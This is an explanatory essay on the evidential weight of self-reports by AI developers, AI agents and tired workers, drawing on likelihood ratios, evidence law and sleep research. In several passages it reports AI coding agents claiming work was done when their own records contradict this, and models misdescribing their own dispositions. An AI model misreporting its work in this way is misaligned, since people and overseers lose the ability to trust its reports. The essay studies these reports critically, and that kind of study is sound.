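# Self-reports about safety by AI developers and AI systems: their weight as evidence

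## When a report about oneself counts as evidence

A self-report is a statement that a person, a company or an AI system makes about its own condition, conduct or safeguards. Regulators, courts, employers and customers often rely on such statements because the reporter has the most direct access to the facts and independent checks cost money or are unavailable. But the reporter usually has something to gain or lose from what the reader concludes. Lawyers and psychologists have long studied how much to believe such statements, and the same question now applies to AI developers and their systems.

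People often report on their own fatigue and lapses. A pilot who nearly dozed off on approach or missed an instruction from the tower can describe it to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a confidential US programme that NASA runs and the Federal Aviation Administration funds. Its archive includes a set of fifty reports on flight-crew fatigue. Companies report on their own tests and safeguards. AI developers that sign the European Union's 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) undertake to publish a summary of their risk assessment findings and protections where managing the gravest risks requires it. The European Commission lets developers rely on the code's safety chapter to comply with the EU's AI Act.

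AI systems report on work they have just done. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user complained of missing database tables to a coding agent, an AI system that edits and runs software. The agent changed the code and reported that the tables would now exist, but the user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent inspected its routine only after the user objected. It then reported that the routine had discarded every database instruction because each one began with a comment.

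### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how closely repeated measurements of the same thing agree. Validity is how well a measurement tracks what its user wants to know. Suppose a night-shift controller fills in her rest log by copying the seven hours of sleep allotted in the roster. If she actually sleeps four, every entry is wrong by the same three hours, and asking her again won't reveal the error.

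AI test results can also be consistent without being accurate. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* distinguishes reproducibility (the same data, code and conditions give consistent results) from external validity (whether results in the test environment are a fair guide to behaviour outside it). A developer whose test questions leaked into the training data can rerun the test and publish the same inflated score each time.

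Agreement among many self-reports does not make them reliable. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 25 language models answered a personality questionnaire, and all of them placed themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale. Most then leaned towards impulsive choices in scenarios that the researchers had built from the same statements.

The measure used to check a self-report can itself be unreliable. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared models' self-ratings with ratings by people who had read the models' answers. The human ratings had reliabilities of only .31 to .62, where 1 means perfect agreement. Two measures cannot be expected to correlate more strongly than the square root of the product of their reliabilities, which limited the correlation here to at most .55 to .78.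 These limits imply that the self-ratings had a reliability of about .98, so they were almost perfectly repeatable, but the gap between them and behaviour remained.

Validity also depends on how the reader uses the answer. The textbook chapter *Validity* (2024) explains that the same set of test scores can serve one purpose well and another badly.

### False, mistaken and incomplete reports

A false report, in the sense that matters for blame, states something the reporter knows is untrue. A mistaken report is also untrue, but the reporter believes it. An incomplete report can mislead by what it leaves out, even if every sentence in it is true.

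A report about oneself can be a lie. In the case behind the U.S. Supreme Court's *Williamson v. United States* (1994), police stopped Reginald Harris with 19 kilograms of cocaine in his rental car. He told a federal agent about a Cuban supplier, a note and a drop-off at a dumpster, then withdrew the story and admitted that he had lied. A report can also be an honest mistake. The FAA notes that even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's figures. Finally, a report can leave things out. The EU code tells developers who lack a required detail about a serious incident to record that gap in their report. Without such a rule, a reader cannot tell whether something did not happen or the developer has not looked.

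Lies and errors are hard to tell apart in an AI system because the difference depends on what the system believed. Yang and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing each claim with the record of the agent's work. They separate claims that the evidence contradicts from claims that go beyond the evidence, which may still be true.

### How far a report should move its reader

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a report is if a claim is true than if it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence* illustrates it with an example from the legal scholar Richard Lempert. A criminal left type A blood at the scene, and the accused has type A blood, as does half the suspect population. The match is certain if the accused is guilty and has a probability of one half if he is innocent, so the ratio is 2 to 1. If only a quarter of the population had type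 A blood, the ratio would be 4 to 1.

A likelihood ratio of 1 to 1 means that the evidence does not help answer the question, however striking it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives the example of a child who rocks back and forth. Only 3% of children who have not suffered abuse do this, but if the figure for abused children is also 3%, the rocking is not evidence of abuse. Likewise, if every company issues a denial whether or not it is guilty, the denial is not evidence of innocence.

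To apply the ratio, the reader starts with the odds of the claim before the report and multiplies:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

Take an example with invented numbers. A regulator asks developers whether they had a safety incident last year, and the prior chance that any one of them did is 20%. A developer that had an incident admits it 40% of the time and otherwise reports "none". A developer that had no incident reports "none" 99% of the time and wrongly reports an incident 1% of the time. Among 1,000 such developers the answers fall out like this:

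| | Reports an incident | Reports "none" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had an incident | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Had no incident | 8 | 792 | 800 |
| Total | 88 | 912 | 1,000 |

Of the 88 developers that report an incident, 80 had one, so an admission raises the chance of an incident from 20% to about 91%. Of the 912 that report "none", 120 had an incident, so a clean report lowers the chance only to about 13%. The formula gives the same answers. The prior odds are 1 to 4. An admission has a likelihood ratio of 40 (40% over 1%), which raises the odds to 10 to 1. A report of "none" has a ratio of about 0.61 (60% over 99%), which lowers them only to about 1 to 6.6.

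A report of "none" is weak evidence here because most developers that had an incident also report "none". If they disclosed incidents 95% of the time, a clean report would cut the chance that one had occurred to about 1%. The value of a clean report therefore depends on how readily developers disclose incidents, which the report itself doesn't show.

If the prior chance were 1% instead of 20%, the same admission would raise it only to about 29%, because the few false admissions from the many innocent developers would outnumber the true ones. Psychologists call ignoring the prior chance the base-rate fallacy.

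Such figures are rarely available in real cases, as legal scholars who distrust the mathematics emphasize. They are especially hard to find for self-reports, because measuring how often wrongdoers admit things requires evidence other than their admissions. A partial remedy is to try a range of assumptions and see which conclusions hold. If the two reporting rates stay fixed and the prior chance is anywhere from 5% to 50%, an admission raises it to between 68% and 98%, and a report of "none" lowers it to between 3% and 38%. An error in the 1% rate of false admissions would change the results much more.

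### Reports against the reporter's interest

That 1% rests on common sense. The U.S. Supreme Court wrote in *Williamson* that reasonable people, even those who are not especially honest, tend not to incriminate themselves unless they believe what they are saying is true. Reports that hurt the reporter therefore usually carry more weight than reports that help the reporter. This reasoning protects only against lies, because someone can sincerely confess to an error that never happened.

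Coding agents' reports on their own work show a similar tilt toward overstating success. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build other agents to order, and found that the agents repeatedly claimed to have finished when their own records contradicted this. Of the 339 disputed claims that Yang and colleagues examined, 69.3% overstated success. That share probably exaggerates the tilt, because the cases began with users' complaints, and users have more reason to challenge a claimed success than an admitted failure.

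People sometimes confess to crimes they did not commit. *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0* (Kassin, Cleary and colleagues, 2025) cites a US registry of more than 3,600 exonerations in which 13% of the wrongly convicted had confessed, rising to 23% in homicide cases. These figures cover only wrongful convictions that came to light; nobody knows how often innocent suspects confess. Pressure can also make confessing serve the speaker's interest. At Salem in 1692, 55 people accused of witchcraft confessed, and most of those executed had refused to, so a confession could save the speaker's life and was hardly a statement against interest.

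Some AI systems admit to faults too readily. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, admitted to four traits it had not been trained to have, including inventing citations and promoting itself, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two models from Alibaba's Qwen family did so on 0% to 2.5%. Some of these admissions may be true, because an ordinary language model may well invent citations without special training. Still, in the hypothetical example above, a false-admission rate of 20% would lower the likelihood ratio of an admission from 40 to 2, and the chance of an incident after an admission from 91% to 33%.

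Some people admit a small fault to hide a larger one. Peer, Acquisti and Shalvi (2014) studied this in *I cheated, but only a little*, using a game in which people guessed coin tosses, scored themselves and collected money for correct guesses. According to HuffPost, more than a third cheated, and 19% of the cheaters later confessed, though the researchers had promised that they could keep the money. Of those who confessed, 40% admitted only part of what they had done, and partial confessions were more common among the biggest cheaters. Other participants believed a partial confession more than a denial but less than a full confession, according to Medical Xpress (2014).

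Each part of such a statement should be weighed separately. "I cheated, but only a little" is strong evidence that the speaker cheated, but "only a little" should get no more weight than any other claim in the speaker's favour. The Court in *Williamson* treated Harris's statements the same way, observing that "one of the most effective ways to lie is to mix falsehood with truth." Harris's admission that he knew about the cocaine deprived him of his only defence, while naming Williamson as its owner might have earned him a shorter sentence.

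### Four uses of a report

How strong a report has to be depends on what its reader wants to do with it. Courts ask separately whether they may consider a piece of evidence at all (admissibility) and how much it should move the decision (weight). The answers can differ. Courts generally refuse second-hand statements as proof of what they assert, though the exceptions include many of a party's own statements. Yet according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Victorian jurist James Fitzjames Stephen conceded that a policeman preparing a case would be negligent to ignore second-hand statements.

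A report needs the least evidential weight when it is used only to open an investigation. An admission with a likelihood ratio of only 2 would raise a suspicion from 20% to 33%, which is enough to justify a cheap inspection. The pilots' programme uses reports this way. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* explains that the agency does not verify the reports and passes information to authorities who can investigate.

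Admissions are most useful for proving a fact against the reporter, provided that the report admits the fact in dispute. US manufacturers must report certain injuries involving their medical devices. Under section 803.16 of the federal rules, in FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 21*, such a report is not necessarily an admission that the device caused the injury. An AI developer that reports an incident may likewise have admitted that something happened without admitting anything about who was at fault.

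It is much harder for a reporter to prove a fact in its own favour. In the invented example, a developer's answer of "none" had a likelihood ratio of 0.61, and a court or regulator that treated it as clearance would be wrong about 13% of the time. Placing the denial beside a damaging admission does not help, since the admission is evidence only of what it admits.

Estimating how common a problem is also requires knowing who stays silent. The FAA advises against using the pilots' reports to determine distributions or trends, because they represent only some of the events that pilots could have reported and the motive to file varies across the industry. In the invented example, 8.8% of developers report an incident and 20% had one. Anyone who knew the admission rates for developers with and without incidents, 40% and 1%, could recover the true figure by subtracting 1% from 8.8% and dividing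 by 39%, the difference between the two rates. Without those rates, even a trend can mislead. If an offer of immunity raised the admission rate among affected developers from 40% to 60%, the reported rate would rise from 8.8% to 12.8% with no change in the number of incidents.

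## How the law treats a party's own statements and a machine's

US federal courts treat the same safety report differently depending on who offers it as evidence. Suppose a developer sells an AI agent that fills pharmacy orders, and the agent sends a patient ten times the prescribed dose. The patient sues, and five documents come to light. The developer had told customers in its system card that its tests found almost no dosing errors. The test team had kept a spreadsheet of each night's results. An engineer had emailed a colleague that the dosing tests were unfinished. A week after the overdose, the developer's safety staff wrote a review of what went wrong. The agent had closed the order with a note saying it had checked the dose against the prescription.

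### Statements by the company

Hearsay is a statement made outside the trial that a party offers to prove that the statement is true. Courts generally exclude it because the other side cannot cross-examine the person who made it. Rule 801(d)(2) of the Federal Rules of Evidence exempts a party's own statements when its opponent offers them. For a company, the exemption covers official statements, statements it adopted as true, statements by anyone it authorised to speak on the subject, and statements by employees about their work while they held the job. The engineer's email is therefore admissible against the developer, even though it was internal and the engineer had no authority to speak for the company. The exemption would not apply if the engineer had written the email after resigning.

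The exemption has no reliability test. The drafters of the original rules justified it by the adversary system, and it is usually explained on the ground that a party can hardly complain that it could not cross-examine itself. The statement need not have hurt the company when it was made, and the speaker need not have had first-hand knowledge. Harris's story in *Williamson* had to pass a stricter test because Harris was not a party to Williamson's trial. The prosecution had to rely on the separate exception for statements against interest, which applies only if the speaker is unavailable to testify and the statement was damaging enough to the speaker to suggest that the speaker believed it. A court can admit a company's statement under Rule 801(d)(2) without judging its reliability, and the jury decides how much it proves.

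The developer usually cannot offer its own system card to prove that the tests went well, because the card is hearsay when the developer offers it. Instead, it must call the people who ran the tests, whom the patient's lawyer can cross-examine. This rule roughly fits how little a company's clean report about itself should change a reader's mind, but it keeps out accurate reports as well as false ones.

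The developer can sometimes put its own statements into evidence despite the hearsay rule. If the patient's lawyer reads the jury one damaging sentence from a document, Rule 106 lets the developer add any other part that the jury should in fairness consider at the same time. Since December 2023 the developer can do so even if the added part is hearsay. For example, if the lawyer reads an engineer's admission that the tests were unfinished, the developer could add the engineer's next line, that only the veterinary doses remained. The developer may also offer a statement for a purpose other than proving that it is true. A warning in the system card proves that the developer warned its customers, whether or not the warning was accurate.

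Outside testers' statements are harder to classify, because a contractor may not count as the company's agent. Suppose an independent tester testifies that the dosing tests were thorough, after telling a friend that they were a sham. Under the rule in force until late 2026, the jury could generally use the earlier remark only to doubt the tester's credibility, unless the tester had made it under oath at a formal proceeding. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2025) set out an amendment that would let the jury treat the remark as proof that the tests were a sham. The committee, which drafts changes to these rules, reasoned that the tester is in court and can answer questions about both versions. The Supreme Court sent the amendment to Congress in April 2026, and it was due to take effect on 1 December unless Congress intervened.

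### Routine records

The test team's spreadsheet has a better chance of helping the developer. Rule 803(6) admits a business record if someone with knowledge made it, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time of the events. The business must also have made such records as a regular practice and kept this one in the course of its regular activity. A records custodian can prove all this in person or by written certificate. The rationale is that a business has a reason to keep its records accurate if it relies on them. The opponent can still keep a record out by showing that its source or the way it was prepared makes it untrustworthy.

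A court would probably exclude the incident review if the developer offered it. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), a train driver gave a statement to a railroad official and a state representative two days after his train struck a car at a crossing, and he died before the trial. The railroad offered the statement as a business record, but the Supreme Court refused to admit it, reasoning that the railroad's business was running trains and that such statements were mainly useful in lawsuits. A developer that reviews every incident could show that this is its regular practice, but the patient would still argue that its staff wrote this review with a lawsuit in mind. The patient could offer the review against the developer without this problem, because Rule 801(d)(2) covers it.

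### Repairs and the reviews behind them

After the overdose, the developer adds a hard limit on doses. Rule 407 bars the patient from using that change to prove negligence, a defect in the product or the need for a warning. The rule's main purpose is to avoid discouraging such repairs. The change is also weak evidence of fault, with a likelihood ratio close to 1, because a careful developer would add the limit after an accident too.

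The bar covers only measures that the developer took after the injury in dispute, which matters for software because developers change it constantly. If the developer added the limit in March, after one patient's overdose, and an older version harmed a second patient in April, the second patient can use the March change as evidence. A patient can also use a change made after their own injury for another purpose, such as showing that a limit was feasible if the developer denies it.

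Rule 407 usually doesn't cover the review that led to the limit, because the rule applies to measures that would have made the harm less likely, and an investigation prevents nothing until somebody acts on it. In *Rocky Mountain Helicopters v. Bell Helicopters Textron* (1986), a federal appeals court declined to extend the rule to tests the manufacturer ran after a crash. Some trial judges have accepted versions of the opposing argument, that a company cannot repair what it has not investigated, so admitting the investigation as evidence may deter the repair. A judge can also compromise by admitting a review's findings and excluding its recommendations.

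Companies have sought broader protection under a privilege for self-critical analysis, which would let them withhold an internal review from opposing lawyers altogether. A federal trial court in Washington, D.C., recognised the idea in *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), which protected the minutes of hospital meetings where staff had discussed a patient's death. The court thought doctors would not criticise each other's work candidly if a plaintiff could read what they said.

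Other courts have been sceptical. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), a seaman sought the minutes of a shipping company's safety committee, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ordered the company to hand them over. The court listed four conditions for the privilege, if it existed at all. The document must come from the party's own critical analysis, the public must have a strong interest in the free flow of such information, disclosure must be likely to curtail that flow, and the party must have written the document in confidence and kept it confidential. The court found that routine safety reviews failed the third condition, because companies already have strong reasons to prevent accidents and the lawsuits that follow them.

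The disagreement is about whether companies would write fewer or blander reviews if opponents could read them, and judges have mostly settled that by intuition. Under the Ninth Circuit's conditions, a published system card could never qualify, and the pharmacy developer's internal review would have a doubtful claim at best. Companies therefore often have lawyers direct their investigations. Attorney-client privilege can then protect what employees tell the lawyers, but not the underlying facts, so the patient can still ask the engineer under oath whether the dosing tests were finished.

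### Broken laws and broken promises

After the court admits the documents, the patient still has to show fault. Negligence means failing to take reasonable care, and a breach of a safety statute can help prove it. Many US states treat an unexcused breach as negligence in itself, while others treat it as some evidence of negligence. Under section 669 of California's Evidence Code, a court presumes negligence if the defendant broke a law, the breach caused the injury, the injury was of a kind the law aimed to prevent, and the victim belonged to the group the law protects. The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a reasonable person who wanted to obey the law would have done.

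Laws that require reports fit this test badly. SB 53, California's 2025 law on the largest AI models, requires their developers to publish a transparency report about each new model. If the pharmacy developer had been covered by that law and had failed to publish a report, the patient would need to show that this failure caused the overdose, perhaps because the pharmacy would have read the report and refused to buy the agent. Violating a law that required a dose limit would be much easier to connect to the injury.

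A company's own policy carries less force than a statute. Suppose the developer had broken a promise, made in its published safety policy, to finish dosing tests before every release. Courts generally let a jury consider such a policy as evidence of what reasonable care required, but they don't treat it as the legal standard. Otherwise a company that set itself stricter rules than the law requires would be worse off than a company with no rules. The policy can still hurt the developer's case, because it shows that the developer foresaw dosing errors and thought the tests practical. A published promise that the developer never meant to keep can also support a claim that it misled its customers.

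### The machine as a witness

The agent's note that it had checked the dose raises a different problem, because the hearsay rules apply only to statements by a person. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a man arrested near the Mexican border said he had still been on the Mexican side. The prosecution showed the jury a Google Earth satellite image on which a digital tack, labelled with coordinates, marked a spot north of the border. The Ninth Circuit accepted that the program had placed and labelled the tack automatically after someone typed in the coordinates. The tack was therefore not hearsay, because a program rather than a person had made the assertion about where the coordinates lay. If someone had placed the tack and written the label by hand, the label would have been hearsay.

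The court left the risk of malfunction to the rules on authentication. Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party authenticate a machine's output by describing the process that produced it and showing that the process gives accurate results. The party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to accept that it does.

Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, argued in *Machine Testimony* (2017) that such rules miss much of the danger. Some machines only pass on what a person said, but others are the source of a claim that the jury must believe or disbelieve, much as it would a witness. That claim can be misleading because a designer built the machine to deceive, a programmer made an unnoticed mistake, or an operator entered bad data. An oath or cross-examination would do little to expose these faults. Roth proposed safeguards suited to machines, including standards for their design and operation,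 access before trial for the opponent to test them, disclosure of their earlier outputs on the same matter, and in some cases testimony from the people who built them.

Access would be especially valuable with a language model. The patient's experts could give the pharmacy agent thousands of similar orders and compare its notes with the record of what it did. If its notes reported a dose check in 30% of the runs in which it made none, that 30% would be one of the two probabilities in the note's likelihood ratio, and one that is rarely available for human reporters.

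Without such safeguards, the rule that machines cannot make hearsay could favour the developer. The hearsay rules would stop it from offering its own engineer's self-serving email to prove that the dose had been checked, but they might not stop it from offering the agent's note. The patient could reply that the developer's staff had instructed the agent to end every order with the words "dose checked", so the phrase resembles a label typed by a person. The patient could also argue that the developer has not shown the notes to be accurate, citing Yang and colleagues' finding that most of the disputed claims they examined overstated success. A judge can also exclude evidence under Rule 403 if the risk of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value.

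### Whether a chatbot's words bind its operator

A company may be liable for what its chatbot tells customers, even if nobody at the company approved the words. Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot said that customers could apply for the reduction after travelling, although another page of the site said the opposite. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected that argument. It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate, and that customers had no reason to trust one page of the site over another.

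The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind other courts. It also concerns a different question from the one in the pharmacy case. Moffatt relied on the chatbot's false answer and lost money, so the wrong was the answer itself. If the pharmacy agent later told the patient "I skipped the dose check", the patient would be offering those words to prove that the agent had skipped it. An operator can be responsible for what its chatbot says even if the chatbot's statements are poor evidence of what it did. In a US court the patient would probably not need Rule 801(d)(2) to have the agent's statement admitted, because under the reasoning in *Lizarraga-Tirado* it would not be hearsay. Its weight would depend on how often the agent admits to things it hasn't done.

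### Proposed Rule 707

The federal evidence committee has spent three years on a narrower gap in Rule 702, whose requirements for expert testimony don't clearly apply when a party offers a program's conclusion without an expert. A party that calls an expert must show that the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. Furman (2026), in the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, gave the example of a facial recognition match presented to the jury by someone who "pressed the button" and doesn't know how the system works.

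The committee responded with a new Rule 707. Its published text covered machine-generated evidence offered without an expert, if Rule 702 would have applied to a witness who gave the same evidence. The court could admit such evidence "only if it satisfies the requirements of Rule 702". The rule also exempted simple scientific instruments, such as a mercury thermometer or an electronic scale. Furman's 2025 report listed likely uses, including software that analyses stock trades to establish what caused a loss and software that compares two works in a copyright case.

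In May 2025 the committee voted 8 to 1 to publish the rule for comment, with the Justice Department against. It stressed that publishing the rule created no presumption in favour of adopting it. Furman (2025) reported that by December the committee had tentatively agreed on guidance for judges about systems that nobody can explain. Under that guidance, a court should usually find that such a system's method has not been shown to be reliable, though a party might overcome this by explaining how the system was trained and proving a low error rate in validation studies. The committee also wanted judges to consider warning juries not to assume that output is reliable or unreliable just because a machine produced it.

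Of the 59 public comments that arrived by the deadline in February 2026, three supported the rule outright, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many critics objected to the word "machine". The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise legal group, pointed out that a computer printout is literally machine-generated evidence. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, also found the rule too broad. Other critics feared that a rule meant to restrict AI evidence would give parties a recognised way to present it without an expert.

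At the committee's meeting in May 2026, participants disagreed about whether parties were already offering AI evidence without experts. The Justice Department's representative said they were not, and that the department would rather have no Rule 707. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender from Idaho, replied that defenders were already seeing it. She distinguished a copy of a phone's contents, which may need no expert, from an AI tool's inferences about the relationships between the people in it. Roth told the committee that, as the rules stand, a judge could admit such inferences through an ordinary witness with no Rule 702 scrutiny, which she called untenable. Her point holds even if such cases are still few, because a judge who faces one has no clear duty to test the software.

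The committee rewrote the rule in response to the criticism. The new draft applies to "artificial intelligence," as defined in a 2020 statute. It requires advance notice to the other side and drops the exemption for simple instruments. Ordinarily an expert would have to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though in exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. Under the accompanying note, judges should consider whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested the system and whether the opponent has access to it. A developer's own claim that its system is accurate would therefore count for less without outside testing.

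Even the new draft would not cover much of what AI systems report about themselves. It applies only to output that would require expert testimony if it came from a person, such as a program's conclusion that a database fault caused the overdose. It probably wouldn't apply to the note that the agent checked the dose, because a human clerk could say the same about their own work as an ordinary witness. The only limits on such a note would still be the authentication requirement and the judge's general power to exclude misleading evidence.

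On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to seek another round of comment on the revised draft, and to discuss it with technical experts and litigators in the autumn. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated a week later that no version could take effect for more than three years. At the panels in Boston on 15 October, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), speakers struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from "ordinary uses of software", the same difficulty that had led to the word "machine" being dropped.

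The panels also discussed a draft Rule 901(c) on deepfakes, convincing fakes made with AI. Under the draft, if one party presented actual evidence of fabrication, the other would have to prove that the item is more likely than not authentic. N+ reported in *OpenAI y Meta Advierten al Poder Judicial de EUA Sobre el Riesgo* that a representative of OpenAI doubted there would ever be a scientific way to detect AI-generated images. Yet only 15 of 931 federal judges surveyed had faced a deepfake challenge. Overley (2026) wrote on 3 November in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project.

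### England

English civil courts treat most of these questions as matters of weight. The Civil Evidence Act 1995 abolished the exclusion of hearsay in civil cases, so the pharmacy developer could put its own system card before an English judge. The judge would consider, among other things, whether the developer could reasonably have called the people who ran the tests as witnesses, and whether anyone involved had a motive to conceal or misrepresent the facts. Civil judges usually decide cases without a jury, so admitting weak evidence is less risky.

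Courts have begun to discount AI output when nobody can explain how it was produced. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), in *Court Gives Little Weight To Expert Evidence Due To Concerns About AI Use*, describes *Abbott v MOD*, in which the High Court gave no weight to expert evidence based on an AI tool because nobody could establish how the tool had reached its results. Under the draft note to Rule 707, an American judge would usually exclude such output before trial.

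In *Cornwall Council v M and F*, a child-care case, a social worker acting as an expert witness first said that Microsoft's Copilot had only helped her organise and draft her report. Under questioning, she confirmed that it wrote the whole of one report from her notes. Two of her reports still contained Copilot's editorial remarks, one of which described a version as more likely to withstand cross-examination. The judge could not place significant weight on her evidence, partly because it lacked rigour. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, has since recommended that experts declare any use of AI that generates or influences the substance of their reports.

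## How accurate people are about their own fatigue and lapses

A tired worker with no motive to deceive may still be wrong about how tired they are, because sleep loss might impair the judgement needed to notice it. Sleep researchers can check this by asking people how alert they feel and then timing their reactions.

### Rating scales and reaction-time tests

Researchers usually measure how tired someone feels with a rating scale. The Karolinska Sleepiness Scale has nine points, ranging from alert to extremely sleepy. On a visual analogue scale, the person marks a point on a line between "sleepy" and "alert", and the researcher converts the mark into a score from 0 to 100. The Samn-Perelli scale, which came out of research on aircrew, runs from 1 (fully alert) to 7 (completely exhausted).

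Researchers often measure attention with the psychomotor vigilance task. For ten minutes, the participant watches for a signal that appears at unpredictable moments and presses a button as fast as possible each time. A well-rested adult typically responds in about three-tenths of a second. Researchers count any response slower than half a second as a lapse.

Neither self-ratings nor reaction-time tests measure fatigue itself. *Predicting and mitigating fatigue effects due to sleep deprivation* (Kayser, Puig and Estepp, 2022) notes that lapses also come from boredom, mind-wandering and heavy mental load, so a slow response doesn't prove that someone was short of sleep. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Hours of Service (HOS) Rule for Commercial Truck Drivers* (2020), investigators have no marker for fatigue as convenient as blood alcohol is for drunkenness. Most studies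 therefore test whether people's ratings of their own fatigue track their reaction times, which is a narrower question than whether they are fit to drive or fly.

### Many short nights

In two 2003 experiments with 48 participants in total, researchers randomly assigned healthy adults to spend eight, six or four hours in bed each night for two weeks, and kept other volunteers awake for three nights. The people on six or four hours got steadily worse on every cognitive test, until their deficits matched those of people who had gone up to two nights without sleep. Their ratings of their own sleepiness rose sharply at first, then hardly changed, and did not differ significantly between the two groups. Kayser and colleagues conclude from this and similar work that sleepiness ratings are not a reliable guide to performance during repeated short nights.

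The levelling-off also appears in *Differential Kinetics in Alteration and Recovery of Cognitive Processes*, which followed young men through a week of restricted sleep. Their average Karolinska score rose from 3.22 to 4.66 by the fourth day, and then only to 4.73 by the seventh. Morning ratings rose significantly during the week but evening ratings did not, so an employer who asked only in the evening could have missed the change.

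People also differ in how much sleep loss harms them. Van Dongen, Baynard and colleagues (2004), in *Systematic interindividual differences in neurobehavioral impairment from sleep loss*, found that these differences are stable, like a trait. Some people who say they cope well on little sleep may therefore be right, but the 2003 results suggest that their feeling of coping is poor evidence of it.

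These experiments mostly compare group averages, so they leave open how well a person's rating predicts their own attention at a given moment. Later studies have examined individuals more closely, with more complicated results.

### Judging one's own test results

In *The Effect of Sleep Loss on Retrospective Metacognitive Judgements Across Five Cognitive Tests*, Sundelin, Jemstedt and colleagues (2025) had half of 182 healthy adults stay awake all night in the laboratory while the other half slept at home. The next day everyone took five short smartphone tests in the morning, at midday and in the afternoon. The tests covered attention, arithmetic, two kinds of memory, and the ability to name the colour of a word's letters while ignoring what the word says. After each test, participants rated their own performance from 1 to 9.

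The sleepless group rated themselves lower, with 51% of their ratings at or above the overall median, compared with 68% in the rested group. They had also done slightly worse on most of the tests, so as a group they were right to rate themselves lower.

Individual participants were poor judges of their own performance. The researchers checked whether each person's self-rating fell on the same side of the median as their score. It did for 55% of the sleepless participants and 59% of the rested ones, when guessing would give about 50%. The researchers estimated a probability of under 1% that sleep loss had reduced accuracy by more than ten percentage points.

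This result conflicts with the common reading of the 2003 experiment, that tired people lose the ability to judge how impaired they are. In the 2025 study, rested people could hardly judge their own performance either. The studies may conflict because the 2003 volunteers had up to two weeks of short nights and rated how sleepy they felt, while the 2025 volunteers missed one night's sleep and rated how well they had done. People know when they have just stayed up all night, but someone in the second week of six-hour nights may have come to regard feeling tired as normal.

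The 2025 measure was also crude, because participants could rate the same performance very differently depending on whether they allowed for the circumstances or compared it with their usual standard. The rested group's self-ratings were already close to guesses, so sleep loss could not make them much less accurate. The study is good evidence that people are poor at judging how their performance compares with other people's, but weaker evidence that sleep loss leaves self-judgement intact.

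### Predicting attention from a rating

*Prediction of Vigilant Attention and Cognitive Performance Using Self-Reported Alertness* (Bermudez, Klerman and colleagues, 2016) gives a more favourable result for self-reports. Seventeen adults lived for weeks in rooms without clocks or daylight, on "days" of almost 43 hours. This schedule let the researchers test them at every stage of the body clock and after different lengths of time awake. Nine of them had the equivalent of only 5.6 hours in bed per 24 hours. The researchers paired each reaction-time session with an alertness rating given within 45 minutes of it.

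Self-rated alertness predicted reaction times better than any other single measure, including hours since waking, accumulated sleep loss and the state of the body clock. Bermudez and colleagues also published counts from which readers can calculate a rating's likelihood ratio for the claim that the person lapsed at least once in the session.

| Self-rated alertness (0 to 100) | Sessions | Sessions with a lapse | Likelihood ratio |
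|---|---|---|---|
| 42.6 or below | 372 | 341 (92%) | 4.1 |
| Between 42.6 and 83.4 | 3,624 | 2,736 (75%) | 1.2 |
| 83.4 or above | 1,030 | 574 (56%) | 0.47 |

A very low rating is fairly good evidence of lapses, and a very high one roughly halves the odds of them. But 72% of the ratings fell in between, where the ratio of 1.2 barely changes the odds. The participants also had nothing to lose by answering honestly, so the ratios probably overstate how informative people's reports at work are.

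People's ratings of their own alertness were a particularly bad guide to their attention when it was night by their body clock and they had slept too little for weeks, even if they had been awake for only two to ten hours. Bermudez and colleagues point out that night-shift workers are often in this state, and that a recent sleep may give them false confidence.

Bermudez and colleagues found ratings useful in 2016, whereas Sundelin and colleagues found them little better than guesswork in 2025. Much of the difference probably comes from what the two studies compared. The 2016 study followed the same people through hundreds of hours of varying tiredness, and the 2025 study ranked people against each other. Ratings seem to follow changes within one person better than differences between people, because one person's 60 may be another's 80. In the 2016 study, a model that combined the rating with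 the other three measures explained about 73% of the variation in reaction times when it was adjusted to each participant, but only 40% when it used one curve for everybody.

Ratings were a much weaker guide to performance in conditions closer to real work. Ferguson, Smith and colleagues (2016), in *Fatigue in Emergency Services Operations*, put 88 Australian volunteer firefighters through three simulated 12-hour shifts. The firefighters dragged hoses and raked debris, some in temperatures of 33 to 35°C and some after only four hours in bed. The best of four rating scales, the Samn-Perelli scale, explained 11.5% of the variance in reaction time. The least informative was the firefighters' rating of how well they expected to perform.

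### Truck drivers' logs

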